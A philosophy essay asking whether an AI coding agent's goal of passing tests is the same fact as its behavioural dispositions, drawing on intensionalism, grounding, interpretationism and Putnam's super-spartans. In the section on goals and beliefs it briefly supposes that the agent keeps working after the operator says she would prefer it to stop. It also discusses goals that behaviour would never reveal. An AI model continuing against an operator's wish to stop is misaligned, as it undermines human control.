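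Sentences with "because" are similar. It sounds right to say that the statement that grass is green is true because grass is green, and wrong to say that grass is green because the statement is true. This suggests two facts, one of which explains the other. But Williamson compares this with a shrub that has two names, "furze" and "gorse". It sounds right to say that furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse, and silly to say that furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze. Since the two names are synonyms, he thinks the two sentences must have the same meaning. He suggests that people hear a difference because they judge "A because B" by whether B would helpfully answer "Why A?".

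Fine answers that we project language onto the world only when we confuse how something is said with what is said, and that we can check for this confusion. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same plant, and the apparent explanation in "furze is as prickly as gorse because they are identical" disappears once we consider the plant apart from its names. Fine willingly gives up that example. But the proposition that it is raining still seems to be true because it is raining, even when we set the words aside.

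This check also seems to separate Socrates from the number 8. It is clearly essential to 8 that it is the very number "9 – 1" refers to, but even when we consider the set that "{Socrates}" refers to, it does not seem essential to Socrates that he belongs to that set. So Williamson's numerical example may involve a mistake about expressions that Fine's example does not. However, the check cannot show that Fine's judgement is right, because anyone who thinks about the set while asking what Socrates is may still dismiss it as irrelevant.

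Psychology could help here, since claims about heuristics are claims about how people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics think the evidence counts against Williamson's account of how people assess conditional sentences. This evidence does not directly test his explanation of judgements about essence. Williamson and Fine also differ over method. Williamson is reluctant to abandon a simple, successful theory because of an apparent counterexample, whereas Fine trusts particular intuitions more and thinks philosophy is not ready for big theories.

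### The appeal of a simple logic

In *Classicism*, Andrew Bacon and Cian Dorr (2023) make a different kind of case for identifying facts, based on logic. They begin with questions that are best settled together. For instance, is being hot the same as being hot and hot? Is an act's being morally right the same as its being morally right and either profitable or unprofitable? According to a view called Booleanism, the answer to all such questions is yes. On this view, sentences that are equivalent in elementary logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") express the same proposition, and similar principles apply to properties and relations.

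Classicism extends Booleanism to the logic of "every", "some" and identity. It holds that two sentences express the same proposition if classical logic proves them equivalent. Bacon and Dorr defend Classicism partly because it is simple and settles many questions at once. They also argue that critics of Booleanism have not produced a comparably systematic theory that predicts their counterexamples. Williamson adds that a theory with too many distinctions leads to the Russell-Myhill paradox about propositions. Hyperintensionalists can avoid the paradox, but only with restrictions that make their theories more complicated.

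Fine disputes the claim that intensional theories are always simpler. He wants to treat "If a test failed, then if a library were missing, M would install it" as equivalent to "If a test failed and a library were missing, M would install it". He argues that his hyperintensional logic allows this for every such sentence and that an intensional logic cannot. Williamson replies that the two forms sometimes differ. We can suppose that a meeting had not been organised and then ask what would have been the case if it had been, but it makes no sense to suppose that it both was and was not organised.

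Booleanism entails a version of intensionalism, by a short proof. Let ∧ stand for "and" and let ⊤ stand for a tautology such as "It is raining or it is not raining". All tautologies express the same proposition, according to Booleanism. Call a proposition broadly necessary if it is identical to ⊤. Now suppose that G ↔ D is broadly necessary:

- G ≡ (G ∧ ⊤), since adding a tautology changes nothing.
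- (G ∧ ⊤) ≡ (G ∧ (G ↔ D)), by the supposition.
- (G ∧ (G ↔ D)) ≡ (D ∧ (G ↔ D)), since each is equivalent in elementary logic to G ∧ D.
- (D ∧ (G ↔ D)) ≡ (D ∧ ⊤), by the supposition again.
- (D ∧ ⊤) ≡ D, so G ≡ D.

The supposition is very strong, however. If no possible system has G without D, or D without G, it follows only that G ↔ D is metaphysically necessary. Lewis and Stalnaker's view implies that everything metaphysically necessary is broadly necessary, but Bacon and Dorr point out that a Classicist need not accept this. A Classicist who doesn't can hold that G and D are distinct even if G ↔ D is metaphysically necessary. Logic alone cannot prove that G and D are equivalent either, since "goal" is not a logical word.

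### Standards in between

There are much coarser standards than identifying facts that obtain in the same possible worlds. Wolfgang Schwarz explains that on the standard interpretation of second-order logic, which lets us generalise about properties as well as objects, "p = q" is true whenever p and q have the same truth value. There would then be only two propositions. Bacon and Dorr reject this because it is necessary that snow is white or not white, but not necessary that snow is white.

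Hardly anyone goes to the other extreme and says that any difference in wording makes a different fact. "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy", for example, seem to report the same fact. Most hyperintensionalists therefore look for a standard in between.

In *On the Logic of Factual Equivalence*, Fabrice Correia calls two sentences factually equivalent if they describe the same situations, where situations are parts of reality and not ways of representing it. "The Mediterranean contains water" and "The Mediterranean contains a substance composed of H2O molecules" are factually equivalent, even though they differ in meaning. A sentence must describe the whole of a situation, so "Brutus is a dog" does not describe a situation that consists of Brutus's being a dog and Maria's being upset. An "or" sentence describes any situation that either part describes, and any situation that combines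 one from each part.

It follows that "P" and "P, or P and Q" are not factually equivalent. Only the longer sentence fits a situation that consists of P and Q together. More surprisingly, Correia also separates "P, or both Q and R" from "P or Q, and P or R", which are equivalent in classical logic. Only the second fits a situation that consists of just P and Q. Correia had earlier defended a logic that treats them as the same, so even a philosopher who wants a standard based on reality may find it hard to say exactly which sentences state the same fact.

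Korbmacher proposes to distinguish properties by what must be the case for a thing to have them. This seems to separate being triangular from being trilateral, since the first requires a figure to have three angles and the second requires it to have three sides. But an intensionalist will say that a closed figure's having three angles is the same state of affairs as its having three sides. The proposal therefore separates the two properties only if we can already separate those states of affairs.

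In the table, "left open" means that we would need further assumptions about the subject to decide the matter by that standard. The last row covers the case where G and D are equivalent as a matter of metaphysical necessity.

| Pair | True in the same possible worlds (intensionalism) | Provably equivalent (Classicism) | Describe the same situations (Correia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea contains water; it contains H2O | One fact | One fact, given that to be water is to be H2O | One fact |
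| P; not not-P | One fact | One fact | One fact |
| P; P, or P and Q | One fact | One fact | Two facts |
| P, or both Q and R; P or Q, and P or R | One fact | One fact | Two facts |
| A figure is triangular; it is trilateral | One fact | Left open | Left open |
| Socrates is Socrates; he belongs to {Socrates} | One fact | Left open | Left open |
| M has G; M has D | One fact | Left open | Left open |

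### What could separate G from D

Suppose G and D are necessarily equivalent. A hyperintensionalist who thinks they are still distinct cannot point to a possible system that has only one of them, but could point to several other differences.

The most obvious difference is in subject matter, since M's goal concerns an outcome, that the tests pass, whereas D concerns the edits, commands and messages that M would produce. An intensionalist will treat this like the sentences about Mary and John, and say that "M has G" and "M has D" describe the same state of affairs but direct our attention to different things. Subject matter alone therefore seems a weak reason to believe in two facts.

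The two claims might instead differ in what makes them true. M's having the goal might consist in one present state of M, while D is a general claim about every circumstance M could meet. But Williamson's question about dragons applies to D. If D's truth consists in M's response to each circumstance, together with the fact that there are no other circumstances, then that fact needs explaining too. A hyperintensionalist who relies on this difference needs an account of what makes general claims true.

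Another possible difference is that D is dispositional and G is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a controversial example from Vera Hoffmann-Kolss. Some people believe that God necessarily exists and is necessarily the only omnipotent being. If they are right, being omnipotent and being God are necessarily equivalent, but only being omnipotent seems to be a matter of having powers. G might also be a state that is not a disposition, even if nothing could have G without having D.

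Williamson's remarks on ethics suggest how an intensionalist would reply. He says that if torturing babies for fun is necessarily wrong, then "torturing babies for fun" and "wrongly torturing babies for fun" pick out the same property, though only the second phrase contains a moral word. The distinction between moral and non-moral therefore applies to expressions, and he does not conclude that the property is really non-moral. An intensionalist could likewise say that "dispositional" applies to descriptions, and that identifying G with D would not show that M's goal is really just behaviour.

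Fine responds to the ethical example by denying that torturing babies for fun is wrong as a matter of metaphysical necessity. He thinks its wrongness is necessary in a different, normative sense. Someone could say the same about M. Perhaps anyone who interprets M correctly ought to ascribe G to it, although a system with D but without G is metaphysically possible. Line 1 of the argument for identity would then be false, and even an intensionalist would have to accept that G and D are two facts.

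The most specific difference involves impossible circumstances. C. S. Jenkins and Daniel Nolan discuss a gifted mathematician, Heidi, who is disposed to find a proof of a certain conjecture if there is one. Unknown to everyone, the conjecture is false, so there could not be a proof. Heidi still seems to have this disposition. But it seems false that she is disposed to find a proof if she is the number 7 and cannot count, which is also impossible.

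Suppose M has to satisfy two tests, one requiring a function to return 3 and the other requiring it to return 4 for the same input. M could face this situation, so D includes whatever M would do in it, such as reporting the conflict. But no program could pass both tests. A hyperintensionalist might say that M is disposed to write such a program if one exists, and that this disposition is part of having the goal but not part of D, which covers only circumstances M could face. Williamson holds that every counterfactual with an impossible condition is trivially true. If dispositions follow such conditionals, M, like every other system, is also disposed to delete the whole project if such a program exists, so the supposed difference disappears.

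None of these arguments is strong enough to show that G and D would be two facts if they were necessarily equivalent. The intensionalist's reasons for counting them as one fact are mostly about which theory is simpler and which judgements to trust, not about goals in particular. For now, it is safer to treat intensionalism as a substantial premise needed to infer identity from necessary equivalence. Those who reject it still have to explain why the two facts are necessarily equivalent, and they often do so by saying that one holds in virtue of the other.

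## Which of two equivalent facts explains the other

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro arrive at the answer that the holy is whatever all the gods love. In Benjamin Jowett's summary of Socrates' objection, in Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, a thing is in the state of being carried because somebody carries it, and likewise a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But the gods love what is holy because it is holy. Being holy and being dear to the gods therefore seem to differ, although Socrates never produces a holy thing that the gods don't love.

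Two people can agree that the gods necessarily love all and only what is holy, yet disagree about which fact explains the other. One thinks things are holy because the gods love them, and the other thinks the gods love them because they are already holy. No biconditional can settle the dispute, since "A if and only if B" is equivalent to "B if and only if A", whereas "A because B" is not equivalent to "B because A".

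People who agree that M has the goal G if and only if it has the dispositions D can likewise disagree about which fact explains the other. One person might think M wants the tests to pass because of how it is disposed to act, while another might think the goal explains the dispositions.

### Grounding

The "because" in these claims need not be causal. The gods' love doesn't make a thing holy in the way a match makes paper burn. Philosophers call the non-causal relation grounding, and say that one fact holds "in virtue of" another. *Is grounding a hyperintensional phenomenon?* gives some standard examples: wholes depend on their parts, sets on their members, moral properties on natural ones, and truths on whatever makes them true.

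On the usual view, nothing grounds itself, and if A grounds B, then B does not ground A. It also holds that if A grounds B and B grounds C, then A grounds C. C. S. Jenkins has proposed counterexamples to the first claim, Elizabeth Barnes to the second, and Jonathan Schaffer to the third. Most philosophers also accept that a ground necessitates what it grounds, though this too has purported counterexamples.

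If grounds necessitate what they ground, then D's grounding G would explain why no possible system has D without G. It would not explain why no possible system has G without D, because something other than D might also be able to ground G. There is a plausible explanation of why the set {Socrates} could not exist without Socrates. A set's identity depends on its members, so only Socrates' existence could ground the existence of {Socrates}. Someone who thinks that D grounds G and that the two are necessarily equivalent needs a comparable explanation of why no system could have G without D.

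### Five answers about D and G

Once we grant that D and G are necessarily equivalent, there are at least five views about how they are related:

- D grounds G. This suits anyone who thinks that a system's mental states depend entirely on how it would behave. Donald Davidson held a similar view about what a speaker's words mean.
- G grounds D. A natural motive is the everyday explanation that M installs the missing library because it wants the tests to pass. Many philosophers would take that explanation to be causal, and it would then give no support to a claim about grounding.
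- M's inner organisation grounds D and G separately. This should appeal to those who think that a goal is an inner representation and that dispositions have a basis inside the object, as a glass's fragility has in its molecular structure.
- D and G are distinct, and neither has priority. The motive here is simply that a biconditional gives no reason to put either side first.
- D and G are the same fact. Intensionalists have to give this answer.

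The answer about inner organisation holds that M's weights ground D and G separately. If the weights instead grounded D and D grounded G, the weights would ground G only by way of D. Separate grounding makes the equivalence of D and G hard to explain, because many different inner organisations could presumably produce D, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if every one of them also produced G.

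The identity answer is compatible with the claim that M's weights ground its dispositions. If the weights ground D, and G is D, then they ground G too. Busse (2024), in *Is Generalised Identity a Basis for Essence and Grounding?*, uses identities in this way. Given that hydrogen and oxygen ground H2O, and that water is H2O, we can conclude that hydrogen and oxygen ground water.

### Interpretationism

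Interpretationism raises Socrates' question especially directly, because it ties a system's attitudes to what somebody would say about them. Daniel Dennett introduced the idea with a chess computer. We could predict its next move from its circuits or its design, but both methods are too slow to be practical. It is much easier to treat the machine as an opponent that wants to win and work out what such an opponent would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

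Dennett's early papers left it unclear whether the machine really has beliefs or it is only convenient to talk as if it did. By 1979 he was claiming that a believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and that believing a particular thing is just having that belief appear in the interpretation that predicts best. Davidson made a similar claim about people, that there is nothing more to learn about a speaker's meaning than a fully informed interpreter could learn, and that "the same goes for what the speaker believes".

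In *Interpretivism*, Byrne turns these remarks into a precise thesis about belief. Someone believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter, given appropriate information, would be disposed to ascribe that belief to them. The thesis is supposed to be a priori, meaning knowable by reflection alone. The corresponding claim about M's goal is that M wants the tests to pass if and only if such an interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that desire to M.

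The interpreter has to work out what the subject believes. If we defined her as someone who is always right about what others believe, the thesis would be trivially true, and giving her a list of the subject's beliefs at the start would be no better. Byrne argues that Dennett and Davidson have different interpreters in mind. Dennett's interpreter uses everyday methods, but with unlimited concentration and perfect eyesight. Davidson's is more like a scientist in a strange country, who notes that someone produced the inscription "es regnet" when it was raining.

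The thesis makes belief what Mark Johnston calls a judgement-dependent concept, meaning that we can know a priori that the concept applies wherever our best opinion would apply it. A simpler example is the view that a state of affairs is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial human observer would judge it good. People who accept this view can still say that an actual person who disagrees with the impartial observer is mistaken.

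The thesis is that M has its goal if and only if the ideal interpreter would ascribe it. According to Byrne, this biconditional leaves open whether M has the goal because she would ascribe it or she would ascribe it because M has it, and there is no obvious reason to treat either side as more basic. So even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish what constitutes the fact that someone believes something.

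A further reason applies only to theories of the mind. The interpreter ascribes beliefs by forming judgements, so she has beliefs herself, and facts about belief appear on both sides of the biconditional. If M has its goal in virtue of what an interpreter would believe about M, then she presumably has that belief in virtue of what a second interpreter would believe about her, and so on without end. If two interpreters' beliefs instead grounded each other, the explanation would be circular, which the usual view of grounding forbids. This seems a strong objection to the claim that ideal judgements ground all attitudes, but it is not an objection to the biconditional.

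Dennett's phrase "all there is to" suggests a claim about what believing consists in, so Byrne's thesis may be weaker than the one Dennett meant. But an interpretationist who wants the stronger claim has to argue for it separately.

David Lewis also wrote about radical interpretation, with a subject called Karl, but he asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" He meant how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, rather than how anyone could find out what Karl believes and wants. The answer need not mention an interpreter, and Byrne accordingly says that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist. An account like Lewis's would give the relation a direction, since the physical facts would determine the mental ones.

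### What the interpreter would have to know

One of Byrne's objections shows that interpretationism has to come close to a theory about dispositions. Suppose you are walking alone through a forest and notice a rabbit. You have seen plenty of rabbits, so you don't react, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead. But you moved exactly as you would have if you had missed it, so an interpreter who knows only your actual movements cannot ascribe the belief.

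The interpreter could ascribe it if she knew that you would have mentioned the rabbit to a hunter on the path, so she needs to know what you would have done in circumstances that never arose. Byrne considers giving her a vast amount of such knowledge and replies that she would then no longer resemble any interpreter in the literature. Neither an ordinary person nor an anthropologist has such knowledge beyond what observation can support.

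Even if the interpreter may miss some of a person's beliefs, and only has to avoid ascribing beliefs he lacks, she still has to know what he would have done in other circumstances. Suppose he looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He might still think the cup is an illusion and be hiding his suspicion, and she can't rule this out from what he actually did.

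By stipulation, an interpreter who knew D would know how M responds in every circumstance it could meet. The missing rabbit therefore doesn't threaten the claim that D is sufficient for G, but it does weaken one way of supporting it, which is to idealise the methods people actually use to interpret each other. Byrne says that none of his objections count against the view that a subject's mental states could not differ without a difference in behavioural dispositions.

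Another objection concerns subjects who affect the interpreter. Imagine a believer some of whose beliefs, by a law of nature, produce rays that confuse anyone watching him. An interpreter who uses everyday methods would get his beliefs wrong. We can't solve this by asking what she would say if the rays were absent, because he would then have different beliefs. The problem arises because the thesis mentions an observer, so a theory on which G depends on D alone avoids it.

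### Interpretationists who claim more than a biconditional

Some interpretationists think that interpretation helps to constitute attitudes. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, describes George, who pretends to be a principled vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him denounce factory farming, sees him refuse meat several times and concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. She is mistaken, which she could not be if her judgement settled what he believes.

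Curry makes attitudes depend on an interpreter's model, her conception of what someone with a given attitude is like. In Nadia's model, someone with the belief avoids burgers even when nobody is watching. George doesn't fit that model, so he lacks the belief even if Nadia thinks he has it. On this view, to have an attitude is to have the dispositions that such a model associates with it, and those dispositions amount to an attitude only in relation to a model that some actual interpreter has.

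If this is right, D alone does not ground G, but D together with somebody's model of an agent that wants its tests to pass might. Curry accepts that people could have merely had dispositions before anyone could interpret them, although when we imagine such people we naturally apply our own models and so describe them as having beliefs.

Appealing to models may not avoid the regress that threatened ideal judgements. Having a working conception of what vegetarians are like is presumably a mental state too, and we can ask what makes it true that Nadia has one. Curry could answer that Nadia also fits somebody's model, but then each interpreter's mind depends on another's, or on her own.

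Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, gives a positive argument for appealing to interpreters' models. M has an enormous number of dispositions, and something must determine which of them together count as having the goal that the tests pass. Curry thinks a dispositionalist can find a principled answer only in interpreters' models or in a less superficial theory, such as one that distinguishes attitudes by the roles that psychologists discover for inner states. This problem is less pressing for D than for human beliefs, because we specified D by its tendency to lead to passing tests. But we chose that specification, so Curry's argument still gives us a reason to ask whether anything about M itself makes D a unit.

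Mölder, in *Belief*, defends a more modest kind of constitution. On this view, people have the mental states that are canonically ascribable to them, whether or not anyone ascribes them. An ascription is canonical if it fits together all the evidence, follows ordinary principles of interpretation and would not need revision. An obvious worry is that the same could be said of boulders. People chose the rule that a rock counts as a boulder if it is more than 25.6 centimetres across, but nobody thinks that classifying rocks helps to constitute boulders. Mölder replies that once the meaning of "boulder" is fixed, measuring a rock is enough to tell whether the word applies, whereas a word such as "belief" needs fresh interpretation in every case, by methods that nobody could fully write down.

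This does mark a difference between beliefs and boulders, but the difference may only be in how we find out about them. A doctor may need uncodifiable skill to recognise a disease that patients would have even if no doctor could recognise it. To show that interpretation constitutes beliefs, Mölder relies on the further claim that having a mental property is nothing more than being describable by a mental predicate. People who take attitudes to be inner states will reject that claim.

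### From grounding to two facts

If M has its goal in virtue of its dispositions, there is a short argument that these are two facts. Let D < G mean that D grounds G:

1. M has G in virtue of having D. D < G
2. No fact holds in virtue of itself. Not (D < D)
3. If for M to have G were for M to have D, then D would hold in virtue of itself. (G ≡ D) → (D < D)
4. Therefore, for M to have G is not for M to have D. Not (G ≡ D)

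Line 3 replaces G with D in line 1, the kind of step that Leibniz's law allows. Socrates reasoned in much the same way about holiness. Unlike arguments from possible cases, this argument applies even if D and G are necessarily equivalent. Anyone who accepts both the argument and the equivalence must therefore reject intensionalism.

Line 1 is less obvious than it looks, and comparing goals with colours does not support it if D and G are necessarily equivalent. A ball is coloured in virtue of being red, which is only one way of being coloured. Similarly, D might be only one way of wanting the tests to pass, since a less persistent agent could want the same thing. But then M could have had G without D, so D and G are not necessarily equivalent, and we can tell that they are two facts without mentioning grounding. To restore the equivalence, we would have to widen D to cover the pattern shared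 by every possible system with the goal. The widened D would no longer be one of several ways of having G, so the comparison would give no reason to think that it grounds G.

Another argument for line 1 is that the dispositions must be prior because we can describe M's edits, commands and messages without mentioning goals. But we can also describe H2O without using the word "water", and that doesn't make a glass's containing H2O prior to its containing water, since these are one fact.

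Ordinary language does not clearly support line 1 either. "M wants the tests to pass because it is disposed to repair the code" sounds odd unless "because" introduces the speaker's evidence, as in "he's at home, because his car is outside".

Line 2 seems hard to deny if a ground is supposed to explain what it grounds, since nobody learns why M has D by hearing that M has D. Jenkins's challenge does not require us to accept "M has D because M has D" as an explanation. On a view like hers, a fact can ground itself, but swapping two names for that fact can turn a true claim about grounding into a false one. If so, even though G is D, "G holds in virtue of D" could be true and informative while "D holds in virtue of D" is false and uninformative.

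Reductionists, who identify G with D, usually make a similar reply without saying that anything grounds itself. They point out that it sounds right to say that Nelly is a vixen in virtue of being a female fox. If the argument about M were good, the same argument would show that being a vixen is not being a female fox, which is absurd. They conclude that "in virtue of" can simply mark the more informative of two descriptions, and that it does so in line 1. Williamson gives a similar explanation of why "because" seems to reveal differences between facts.

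Whether the reply works depends on what kind of expression "in virtue of" is. *Is grounding a hyperintensional phenomenon?* distinguishes two views. On the first, grounding is a relation between facts, and grounding claims contain names of those facts, as in "the fact that D grounds the fact that G". If grounding also runs in only one direction and nothing grounds itself, we can swap two names for the same fact without changing whether the claim is true. On the second, grounding claims join two sentences with a word like "because", and swapping necessarily equivalent sentences can make a true claim false.

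This creates a dilemma for the argument. If "in virtue of" expresses a relation between facts, line 3 is secure, but a reductionist will reject line 1 because it already implies that there are two facts. If "in virtue of" joins sentences, a reductionist can accept line 1 as a harmless remark about vixens or goals, but line 3 is open to doubt. The paper suggests that some fine distinctions concern how the world is, and an omniscient and perfectly rational God would need them to think about it. Others are needed only to describe the minds of people who are ignorant or less than fully rational. The argument succeeds only if the difference between "D" and "G" in line 1 is of the kind that God would need.

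### Defining grounding through identity

Correia and Skiles try to define grounding in terms of identity. When one fact might ground another, their definition says that D grounds G if and only if two conditions hold:

- For some R, for G to be the case is for D or R to be the case.
- There are no R and S such that for D to be the case is for either both G and R, or S, to be the case.

Under the first condition, D is a way for G to be the case and contains nothing irrelevant to G. This also explains why grounds necessitate what they ground. If for M to have G is for D or R to be the case, then M necessarily has G if it has D. The second condition prevents two facts from grounding each other.

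Correia had earlier worried that a definition like this would turn every grounded fact into an "or" fact. The existence of {Socrates} depends on the existence of Socrates, but it doesn't seem to consist in either Socrates existing or something else being the case. Correia and Skiles answer that R can be the grounded fact itself. For {Socrates} to exist is for Socrates to exist or for {Socrates} to exist, and there is nothing suspicious about that. This removes the worry, but we then learn rather little from the first condition about how the ground gives rise to what it grounds.

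The definition implies that no fact grounds itself. If G were D, then for D to be the case would be for either both G and G, or G, to be the case, which the second condition rules out. On this account identical facts also have the same grounds, so lines 2 and 3 of the argument are both correct. Correia and Skiles can dismiss the example of Nelly because the relation they define concerns the world, not how we represent it. In that sense, her being a female fox does not ground her being a vixen.

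But now we can't use the argument to settle whether G is D. To establish line 1, we would have to show that the second condition holds, and it fails if G is D. So we can't know that D grounds G unless we already know whether G is D. The definition supports every other step of the argument, but line 1 is the step that a reductionist disputes.

Busse thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because identity cannot give grounding its power to determine and explain. On Busse's alternative, there are many specific grounding relations, and joining facts with "and" or "or" gives only two of them. If that is right, a defender of line 1 could try to identify the particular relation by which dispositions give rise to a goal, without first settling which facts are identical. The defender would still have to explain what that relation is, and it is much less clear how a set of tendencies to edit files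 would make up a want than how two facts make up their conjunction.

### "Nothing over and above"

People sympathetic to behaviourism often say that goals are nothing over and above dispositions. This can mean that M's having its goal just is its having its dispositions, or that M has the goal in virtue of the dispositions, with nothing else needed. These claims are different. For example, the set {Socrates} might be nothing over and above Socrates in the sense that his existence is all it takes for the set to exist, but the two are not identical, since the set has a member and Socrates does not.

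In a passage Byrne quotes, Davidson denies that the social nature of language makes meaning "nothing but" observable behaviour, but he maintains that observable behaviour entirely determines meaning. Byrne finds the argument for determination unconvincing. It seems to rest on the fact that we learn what people mean by observing them, but we learn about many things from evidence that does not make them what they are, as when an astronomer learns about a star from marks on a photographic plate.

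Someone who holds that D and G are the same fact has no link between them to explain. But she has to explain away every apparent truth of the form "M has G because it has D", and give up any theory on which only one of them causes M's behaviour. Someone who holds that D grounds G can accept such statements as true, but has to say how one fact gives rise to the other. If she also thinks that the two facts are necessarily equivalent, she has to reject intensionalism, the view that necessarily equivalent facts are identical, and explain why nothing but D could ground G.

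On both readings, engineers who know that M has D can normally infer that it has G. The exception is a version of the grounding view on which one fact can ground another without necessitating it. Stephan Leuenberger and Alexander Skiles have each proposed cases of this kind. If they are right, D could ground G in M while another possible system had D but lacked G, so an inference from one system to another would need a further premise about their circumstances.

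We can find out whether a speaker means identity or grounding by asking her whether, conversely, M's dispositions are nothing over and above its goal. She has to say yes if she means identity and no if she means grounding.

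## Behaviour without the goal, and the goal without the behaviour

If a system could have the goal without the dispositions, or the dispositions without the goal, then the two are not the same fact. The engineers who study M want to infer its goal from its dispositions, so they need to worry only about the second case, in which a system behaves exactly like M but has no goal.

### Pain that never shows

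The best-known example of a mental state without its usual behaviour comes from *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965), which describes an imaginary community of "super-spartans". The adults have learned through years of training to suppress every wince and scream because they think it important not to show pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does. They may admit to it, but always in a pleasant, even voice.

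A behaviourist might reply that we can still ascribe pain to the species because the community's children cry. Putnam therefore supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born already speaking the language and sharing their parents' convictions. He then imagined that one adult gives up the ideology, begins to wince, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to accept the seemingly absurd conclusion that we can properly ascribe pain to all the others only because this man lived.

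In the last version of the story, the inhabitants of the "X-world" do not even admit to having pains and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that the pain is intolerable and that screaming would disgrace the family, but will never tell anyone. Putnam concluded that "from the statement 'X has a pain' by itself no behavioral statement follows", not even one about what normally happens.

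Putnam thought that pains normally cause pain behaviour, much as a virus causes the symptoms of polio. When researchers discovered the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had turned out not to have polio. If M's goal caused its behaviour in this way, M could have either without the other.

Some behaviourists would object that the story is untestable, since nobody could tell an X-worlder from a person who has never felt pain. Putnam answered that only tests of outward behaviour would fail to tell them apart. Researchers might find a simple code that translates waves from human brains into the person's unspoken thoughts, and find that the same code translates waves from X-worlders' brains into coherent complaints about pain. The best explanation would then be that X-worlders are in pain. The hypothesis is testable because evidence could support it in this way and later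 evidence could overturn it, for example if a second kind of wave decoded into gloating about having fooled the Earthlings.

### A wish that is always suppressed

Pain may be a special case, because it feels a certain way whatever it leads to, whereas goals seem more closely tied to action. A better example might therefore be a monk who wants to see the sea again. He has vowed to give up all such wishes, and keeping the vow matters more to him than anything else. He never goes to the coast or mentions it, and he politely declines any offer of a trip, just as a monk with no interest in the sea would. Yet he thinks about the waves most evenings and has to put the thought aside.

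The monk still has outward dispositions that go with his goal. If the abbot released him from his vow, he might take the next train, and his dispositional profile includes what he would do in that case. For a true counterpart to the X-world, we have to suppose that nothing outside the monk would make him show the wish in his behaviour, perhaps because anything that loosened his vow would also end the wish. He would then be like the glass in an example Schlosser describes, which is fragile now even though a sorcerer would change its inner structure just before any blow. It seems possible that the monk wants to see the sea now, even though he would never go.

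Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* distinguishes capacities from dispositions by allowing the conditions for exercising a capacity to include internal states. In this sense, the monk may still have the capacity to act on his wish, because he would go to the sea if he stopped caring about the vow and kept the wish. But that condition concerns his mind, so anyone who relies on it is no longer describing only outward dispositions.

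The example is more convincing for desires than for intentions. A person can have a desire that is always outweighed by other desires. But a person who intends to do something has settled on doing it, and it is hard to make sense of an intention she wouldn't act on in any circumstance. The example also depends on the monk's evening thoughts, because without them little would be left to make it true that he wants to see the sea.

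### Masked dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that people can hide their attitudes but denies that this is a problem for dispositionalists. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he says that the dispositions that make up an attitude hold only when other things are equal and nothing interferes. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous is disposed to say so, but might keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair.

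Schwitzgebel makes the same point about the super-spartans by comparing pain with solubility. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants guard their only pool of water so carefully that membranes automatically enclose anything that falls into it. Sugar never dissolves there, but it is still soluble, and solubility is still a disposition. The X-worlders' determination not to show pain is like the membrane, so pain could still be a disposition even though they never show it. Schwitzgebel is objecting only to Putnam's argument, since his own dispositional theory covers belief and other attitudes but not pain.

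The comparison seems right, but it does not help identify G with D. It allows a system to have a disposition that would never show in anything the system did, whereas D is a fact about what M would produce in each circumstance. Two monks could respond alike in every circumstance even if only one had a masked disposition to go to the sea. To find the masked disposition, we need to know which interference to imagine removed. A chemist can describe the membrane around the sugar without mentioning anything mental, but the interference in the monk's case is a vow that he wants to keep.

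Schlosser thinks that appeals to masking miss a deeper problem. The desire to keep a belief to oneself does more than block its expression, because the way beliefs and desires affect each other is part of what makes them beliefs and desires. An analysis that leaves out this interaction is therefore incomplete.

### One profile and several goals

Goals produce behaviour only together with beliefs, and the objection to behaviourism based on this point is usually credited to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. In Block's version, a person who wants an ice cream cone will not take one if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if she would rather not owe a favour. So no single desire has its own fixed pattern of behaviour.

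Conversely, different goals combined with different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a test fails because a function adds two numbers that it should multiply, and M corrects the operator. Each row of the table would explain the edit.

| What M wants | What M believes |
|---|---|
| The tests to pass | The edit will make the test pass |
| To please the operator | The edit will make the test pass, and passing tests please the operator |
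| The tests to fail | The edit will make the test fail |

D includes much more than this edit, so it rules out many such explanations. Suppose the operator writes that she would be happier if M stopped work. An agent that wanted to please her would normally stop, but we have stipulated that M carries on. We can still suppose that M wants to please her, but only if it is certain that passing tests please her whatever she says. We can suppose that M wants the tests to fail only if it confuses passing with failing everywhere, even when it reads a report of success. But then it is doubtful that M has beliefs about failing at all, since they may simply be beliefs about passing that we have labelled wrongly.

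So D still fits more than one combination of goal and belief, provided that no evidence could change the belief. (There are also mathematical results about recovering goals from behaviour, but the example does not depend on them.)

An M that wants to please the operator may still have G. It wants the tests to pass because that would please the operator, just as a commuter wants the train to run because she wants to get to work. If G includes wanting the tests to pass as a means to something else, M has G either way, and D leaves open only why M wants them to pass. If G means wanting the tests to pass for its own sake, D is not sufficient for G.

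Block makes a related observation about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. A person could perfectly fake being in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly fake being intelligent. Goals are like intelligence in this respect, because an agent that pretended to pursue an outcome in every circumstance would have to pursue it.

### Matching whole sets of attitudes

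One reply to Chisholm and Geach is to stop looking for the profile of a single goal. All of a system's goals and beliefs together give rise to its whole profile, and perhaps we can match the one to the other. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, have a technique for this that David Lewis developed. They write down how the various mental states affect behaviour and each other, and then replace the mental words with variables. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can do the same if the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions. Applied to M, a very simple version would say that M has G if and only if it has internal states x and y such that:

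- messages about the project tend to change y but not x, and
- x and y together tend to produce edits and commands that lead to passing tests, when the messages that produced y were accurate.

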